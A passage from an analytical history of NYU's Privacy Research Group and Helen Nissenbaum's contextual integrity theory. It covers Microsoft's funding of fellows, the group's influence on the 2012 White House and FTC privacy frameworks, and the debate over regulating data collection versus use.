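Hall joined the US Department of Commerce in 2015. NTIA's *Travis Hall* describes him as overseeing policy on AI, privacy and cybersecurity at NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency. He has since moved to the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, where he directs its work with the states.

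These projects share a question more than a method, since ethnography, the history of identification and surveys about smart locks require quite different skills. Many scholars outside NYU also studied the values in technology, and Grimmelmann's adjectives describe good humanistic work almost anywhere. His label is useful as a description of how the group looked to an admiring reviewer in 2010, but he did not compare NYU with other universities.

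### Public grants and Microsoft's money

Public money funded much of Nissenbaum's own research. In November 2008, she advertised a research post on projects funded by the National Science Foundation (Nissenbaum, 2008, *post-doc position*). EPIC lists the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the Department of Homeland Security and the Ford Foundation among her supporters. Joseph Lorenzo Hall's online CV, *Joseph Lorenzo Hall*, shows that a grant from the US health department supported his year under Nissenbaum, when he worked on the security and privacy of health records technology.

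The institute's fellows' programme began in 2009, according to NYU Law. Eight people on its list of former fellows started earlier, so the institute must already have been hosting fellows on a smaller scale under a different arrangement.

Microsoft was paying for fellowships by early 2012. Cybertelecom's *NYU Privacy Research Fellowship* (2012) reproduces a call for fellows to start that fall. The call credits "a generous grant from Microsoft Corporation". New York University's *Privacy Fellowship* (2013), dated February 11, also credits Microsoft. On February 20, Brad Smith, Microsoft's general counsel, spoke to the PRG on "Privacy at Microsoft". On June 4, the law school announced that Microsoft had given the institute $1 million.

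The company had been funding fellows for at least a year before Smith's talk, so the talk did not start the relationship. Nothing on record connects the talk to the company's decision to give more.

Microsoft did not restrict the gift to a particular project. The institute planned to use it over four years to expand the fellows' programme to cover cybersecurity and innovation in information technology, including antitrust. Spread evenly, the gift would provide $250,000 a year. The announcement also lists Nissenbaum as the institute's director, so she had taken over by June 2013.

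Ira Rubinstein, one of the institute's senior fellows, had spent 17 years in Microsoft's law department and had run its regulatory affairs and public policy group. The 2012 and 2013 calls list him among the people who might supervise the fellows' joint research. Someone with his experience knows how companies respond to regulation, which is useful to scholars who have only read the statutes. His role also meant that a former Microsoft lawyer could be supervising researchers on a Microsoft grant.

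A company that pays for research on its own regulation can benefit without dictating any findings. It can support scholars who already agree with it, or subjects that cause more trouble for its competitors. A fellow on a one-year contract may also avoid criticising the company without being asked. The 2013–14 call raises this concern because it made education privacy a special focus, particularly where schools used cloud computing and other outside services, and Microsoft sold cloud services to schools. But education privacy was also an obvious subject for a privacy institute at the time, and the call does not mention Microsoft having a role in choosing the subject or the fellow.

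An unrestricted gift lets the recipient decide what to study. Public grants often leave less choice. The researcher Nissenbaum advertised for in 2008 had to work within existing projects, and Hall's grant was for health technology. Government funders also have their own interests. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, has its own views on surveillance. But an unrestricted gift runs out, and an institute that hopes for another has a reason not to annoy the donor.

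The best evidence of independence is two talks on use regulation, the proposal to regulate what companies do with personal data and leave them largely free to collect it. Craig Mundie, a senior adviser at Microsoft, argued for this approach in *Foreign Affairs* in 2014. Nissenbaum opposed it, and NYU Law's calendar lists her November 2016 talk "Must Privacy Give Way to Use Regulation?" Daniel Susser, an ILI fellow, had presented "Against the Collection/Use Distinction" in February 2016. If Microsoft hoped its money would win support for use regulation, that did not happen here. Susser's talk is the stronger evidence, because a fellow on a short contract has more to lose than an established professor.

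In September 2012 Nathan Newman, a fellow until 2014, spoke on Google, antitrust and control of user data. The subject suited Microsoft, which was then urging regulators to act against Google. But the calendar does not show who paid for Newman's fellowship, and many people with no connection to Microsoft were worried about Google's power.

A proper test would compare the fellows Microsoft paid for with those it did not, but the institute's list does not separate the two groups. Even with that information, it would be hard to find people in the field whom Microsoft had never supported. Zimmer held a Microsoft fellowship at Yale after leaving NYU, Stark became a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in Montreal, and Barocas works at Microsoft Research in New York. The 2018–19 call for fellows names no funder, but the institute's current research director, Sebastian Benthall, lists Microsoft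 among his funders, with the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

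## How far did the group's work shape technology policy?

The best case for the group's influence rests on two government documents from early 2012. In February, the White House's *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World* proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights with seven principles. Most restated older ideas, such as data security and people's right to see and correct their records. The third, "Respect for Context", resembled Nissenbaum's ideas. It gave consumers a right to expect companies to handle personal data in ways "consistent with the context in which consumers provide the data".

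One of the White House's examples is a phone game that lets people save their progress. The company may collect each phone's identification number because the save function requires it. If the company also passes the numbers to advertisers, it should tell the players and let them prevent it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, published its own report in March. In 2010 its staff had proposed that companies should generally give people a choice about their data, except for five "commonly accepted" practices such as preventing fraud and delivering orders. Businesses objected that a fixed list would discourage new services. According to the FTC, the Center for Democracy & Technology worried instead that one of the five, "internal operations", was too broad, because a mapping app could use it to justify storing its customers' daily movements.

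The FTC's *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change* (2012) replaced the list with a test. A company need not offer a choice if a practice is consistent with the context of the transaction or with its relationship with the customer, or if the law requires or specifically authorises it. Under this test, a car dealer can keep a buyer's details for years to manage service records, but should offer a choice before selling them to a data broker, because that has little to do with buying a car. The commissioners applied the same standard to data collection and noted that it was consistent with the White House's principle.

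### Who put "context" into the frameworks?

The Atlantic credited Nissenbaum with "a vital role" in changing how regulators thought about consumer data. Its article cited the FTC report's 85 uses of the word "context" as one measure of her success. The article's opening appears in Nextgov's *The philosopher whose fingerprints are all over the FTC's new approach*.

The word count is weak evidence, because "context" is an ordinary word. The FTC also writes about location data "in the mobile context" and about offering choices "at a time and in a context" that suits the consumer, and neither phrase depends on a theory of privacy. The count also can't show where the FTC got the idea.

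In a footnote to its principle, the White House quotes eight of the more than 100 comments that the Commerce Department had received on an earlier policy paper. One of the eight came from Nissenbaum, Kenneth Farrall and Finn Brunton, who recommended context as a source of "baseline substantive constraints on data practices". The footnote also cites *Privacy in Context*. The White House calls its principle a "substantive standard", which is close to what the three had asked for.

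The other seven comments came from companies and groups such as AT&T, Google, Intel and the Online Publishers Association. Several of them used "context" to argue for flexible rules, which is nearly the opposite of what Nissenbaum intended. The White House also said it had derived the principle from two older ones: that companies should state why they are collecting data, and should use it only for the purposes they stated. Nissenbaum was therefore one identifiable source among several.

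Nissenbaum's influence on the FTC is harder to establish. When the FTC introduces its test, it compares the test to suggestions from Microsoft and the trade associations of the cable and drug industries, and does not mention her. Some of her influence may have reached the agency through the White House. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *FTC Adopts Final Privacy Report* (2012) that the final report brought the staff's proposals into "close alignment" with the administration's.

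NYU Law claimed a larger role for the institute when it announced Microsoft's gift in June 2013, saying that ILI fellows had written public comments "contributing substantially" to both frameworks. The White House's footnote shows that officials noticed a comment by Nissenbaum and two colleagues, but "substantially" is generous for one citation among eight. The claim has even less support in the FTC's case.

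According to the same announcement, fellows worked on an appellate brief in *United States v. Jones*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the police had carried out a search by attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and following its movements. The institute identifies neither the brief nor the fellows. The case suited them, since tracking a car on public roads is a good example of privacy in public. But the majority relied on the physical intrusion on the car, so it did not need a theory of privacy in public. Justice Sonia Sotomayor came closer to such a theory in a separate opinion, where she wrote that a record of someone's public movements reveals their political, religious and sexual associations. It is not known whether the fellows' brief influenced her opinion.

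### Four meanings of "context"

Google, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and EPIC all welcomed the Bill of Rights, although the latter two rarely agree with Google about privacy. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) suspected that they agreed only because each understood "context" differently. Her argument was already well advanced when she presented it to the PRG on April 22, 2015. She had taken a version to a conference in 2013 and sent the paper to a journal in March 2015.

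Nissenbaum found four meanings of "context" in the debate: a technology platform, such as email or a social network; a company's business model; an industry; and a social domain, such as medicine, education or family life. In contextual integrity, the word has the last of these meanings.

To show how much depends on the choice, she asks how each meaning would have shaped the US law on whether a telephone company may listen to its customers' calls. Her reasoning comes to this:

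| Meaning of "context" | What sets the limit | Could the company scan calls for advertisers? |
|---|---|---|
| Technology platform | What the network makes possible | Yes, if the equipment can do it |
| Business model | What the company finds profitable | Yes, if advertisers will pay |
| Industry | What phone companies generally do | Perhaps, unless competition for customers discourages it |
| Social domain | What people need phone calls for | No |

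The actual law matches the last row. A phone company's staff may intercept a call when necessary to provide the service or protect the company's property, and may monitor calls at random only for quality checks. Nissenbaum calls this "a brilliant compromise". If companies could listen more freely, people might avoid intimate or political conversations on the phone, and businesses might stop discussing their plans on it. The network would be less useful to everybody, including people with nothing to hide.

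Congress had already settled this example in her favour, but mobile apps are harder. A government-sponsored process had produced a single code of conduct for them. Nissenbaum accepted it as a minimum but thought that Fitbit, which records exercise, should have different duties from Uber. She seems right, but it isn't obvious which duties Fitbit should have, because a record of someone's daily steps might belong to medicine, to sport or to an employer's wellness scheme, and each has its own norms.

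Her other example is Google Buzz, a social network that Google built on its email service in 2010. Under the first two meanings, Buzz looked like a good idea because Google had the data and wanted to compete with Facebook. But people use email to write to their doctors, employers and former partners as well as their friends, and many were furious. Nissenbaum credits the example to Ira Rubinstein, her colleague at the institute, so at least one member of the group influenced the paper.

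The White House's text supports Nissenbaum's concern about treating a company's business model as the context. It calls the terms between a company and its customers "another key element of context" and adds that the principle does not rule out any particular business model based on advertising. Companies write those terms. If they also define the context, they can decide how much data they need and how long to keep it, because both limits depend on why the data is collected.

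A company may go beyond the context if it gives customers a more prominent notice and a choice. Consent therefore still determines what a company may do, with context affecting only how clearly it has to ask. The FTC's test works similarly. Nissenbaum wanted norms to limit what companies could ask for. The White House came closest to this when it encouraged advertisers not to collect data that could affect decisions about jobs, credit or insurance, but it did not require them to comply.

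Nissenbaum proposed to amend the principle by adding one word, so that companies would have to respect the "[social] context".

### Can norms guide a regulator?

That amendment would help only if regulators can use social norms to decide what to do. The privacy scholars James Rule, who had commented on the 2013 version of her paper, and Alexandra Prégent have both criticised contextual integrity on this point, arguing that contested or unsettled norms cannot guide regulation.

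If an insurer asks to see applicants' genetic test results, it can argue that insurance has always depended on knowing the risks, while the applicants can argue that medical results have always been confidential. Both norms are real. A new product may have no norms at all, and a regulator who waits for them to form may find that the manufacturer has created them. Nissenbaum recognises this danger, citing Mark Zuckerberg's statement that Facebook had changed privacy norms. She points out that if technology defines the context, he was right by definition.

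Existing norms are only a starting point for Nissenbaum, who would have regulators compare the old flow of information with the new one in three stages:

1. Who gains and who loses from the change, including any shift in power?
2. Is the result fair, and what does it do to values such as autonomy and democracy?
3. Does it serve the purposes of the context?

Lax controls on medical records, for instance, might save a hospital money, but if patients avoid tests because they fear who will see the results, diseases will go untreated and may spread, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Nissenbaum would leave much of this work to specialists in medicine or education, who know their fields better than privacy experts do.

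This answer works well for unsettled norms, because a regulator can ask what medicine is for even if the technology is new. It works less well for contested norms, because people who disagree about a norm often disagree about its purpose too. Nissenbaum's own list of values in American healthcare includes frugality, equal access and patient autonomy, so the insurer and the applicants could each find support in it. Somebody with political authority would have to choose between them. But the FTC's power to act against "unfair" practices also requires such choices, and few people conclude that the FTC should have no such power.

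In her 2011 essay, Nissenbaum allowed that notice and consent might be the best approach for an interim period, because institutions like those that make medical consent trustworthy could take decades to develop. The PRG has continued to work on the problem. NYU Law's calendar lists an October 2023 talk by Benthall, "Adaptively Regulating Privacy as Contextual Integrity", whose title suggests that regulators should revise the rules as circumstances change.

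### Collecting the haystack

Under both 2012 frameworks, companies were to limit the data they collected. In May 2014, however, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended that policy focus more on how organisations use big data and less on how they collect and analyse it. Craig Mundie, the Microsoft adviser who had argued in *Foreign Affairs* for regulating how data is used, sat on the council.

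A reasonable argument for this view is that nobody can predict every good use of data when it is collected. Facebook had given the FTC the example of Netflix, which first recorded customers' film preferences to send them the right videos and later used the same records to recommend others. A strict limit on collection might have prevented a service that customers liked.

The PRG took up the question within a year. Joris van Hoboken compared the two approaches in an April 2015 talk, "From Collection to Use Regulation?", and Susser and Nissenbaum gave talks on the subject in 2016.

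Schneier (2016), in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, summarised a lecture that Nissenbaum had given at Brown University that March. She argued against what she called "big data exceptionalism", the view that collecting large amounts of data is harmless and only its use matters. She drew on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it, a condition he calls domination. For example, a tenant whose landlord can evict her whenever he likes has to keep him happy, however kind he is. Nissenbaum argued that a company or government with a large store of personal data has the same kind of power over the people in it.

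A reader of Schneier's blog objected that governments already have the physical power to do far worse things than read people's email, but the law stops them. If domination means having the legal authority to interfere arbitrarily, limits on use are enough to prevent it.

This is a serious objection, but limits on use are hard to enforce. A person who loses a job offer because of an old search query will probably never find out, whereas data that nobody collected cannot cause the problem. Another reader argued similarly that once data exists, its use cannot be limited in any meaningful way. That goes too far, since banks and hospitals do obey some limits on data use. Still, the argument supports Nissenbaum's conclusion without relying on Pettit's theory of freedom.

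Contextual integrity also gives her a simpler argument. Collecting data is itself a flow of information from a person to a company, so the theory applies to it whatever the company later does with the data.

### Testimony on hiring software

On July 1, 2015, Solon Barocas testified at a meeting held by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, to mark its fiftieth anniversary. He and Andrew Selbst prepared the written statement together. The EEOC's page for the testimony, Barocas and Selbst (2015), lists Barocas as still affiliated with the ILI.

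The two had released their draft on disparate impact only the year before and had not yet published the final version. Their work therefore reached the agency responsible for the law it discussed less than fifteen months after Barocas presented it to the PRG. Testimony is a more direct route to a regulator than a footnote, but the invitation shows only that the EEOC wanted to hear the argument.

The EEOC published guidance on disparate impact and hiring software in May 2023, almost eight years later. By then many other researchers and advocates had made similar arguments, so Barocas and Selbst do not deserve most of the credit. The EEOC removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration, and that April President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority.

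### What became law

President Obama promised in 2012 to work with Congress to put the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights into law. His administration published a draft bill in February 2015, but Congress never passed it. A year after the draft, the New York Times reported that critics thought the effort had fallen short, according to i360Gov's *Obama's Effort on Consumer Privacy Falls Short, Critics Say*.

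The White House also had a plan that did not depend on Congress. Companies, consumer groups and academics would negotiate codes of conduct, and the FTC could enforce a code against any company that publicly adopted it. This process produced the code for mobile apps. But companies could refuse to adopt a code, so the process was a weak way to impose a norm they disliked.

The FTC's framework was not binding either. The FTC described it as a set of best practices and said that, where it went beyond existing law, it was not a template for enforcement or regulation. According to *Balancing Privacy and Innovation*, the FTC's March 2012 testimony to a House subcommittee, the commissioners asked Congress to consider a general privacy law, and Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch dissented from the report.

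The FTC's cases from those years relied on an older idea, that companies must not deceive consumers. It had accused Google, over Buzz, and Facebook of misleading people about how private their data would be. The settlements required each company to run a privacy programme, with outside audits for 20 years, and to get people's consent before making certain changes to how it handled their data. These obligations are substantial, but they came from broken promises, so a company that promises its users very little is less exposed to this kind of case.

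Since 2018 the states have done much of what Congress did not, and 23 of them now have comprehensive privacy laws. The FTC changed its vocabulary, and in 2022 it began considering rules on what it called "commercial surveillance". It had not adopted any by April 2025. That month María Angel gave the PRG a talk about the change in vocabulary, called "Breaking Up with Privacy". It is unclear how far the 2012 test still guides the FTC in 2026.

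US privacy law is still built mainly around explicit disclosure and put into practice through notice and consent, according to Chase Chen's abstract for an April 2026 talk to the PRG, listed by NYU Law. Chen examines advertising that reveals someone's sexual orientation, such as an ad based on their browsing that appears on a shared family computer. Because the person never disclosed their orientation, a law based on disclosure has trouble addressing the harm. Chen uses contextual integrity to explain what went wrong.
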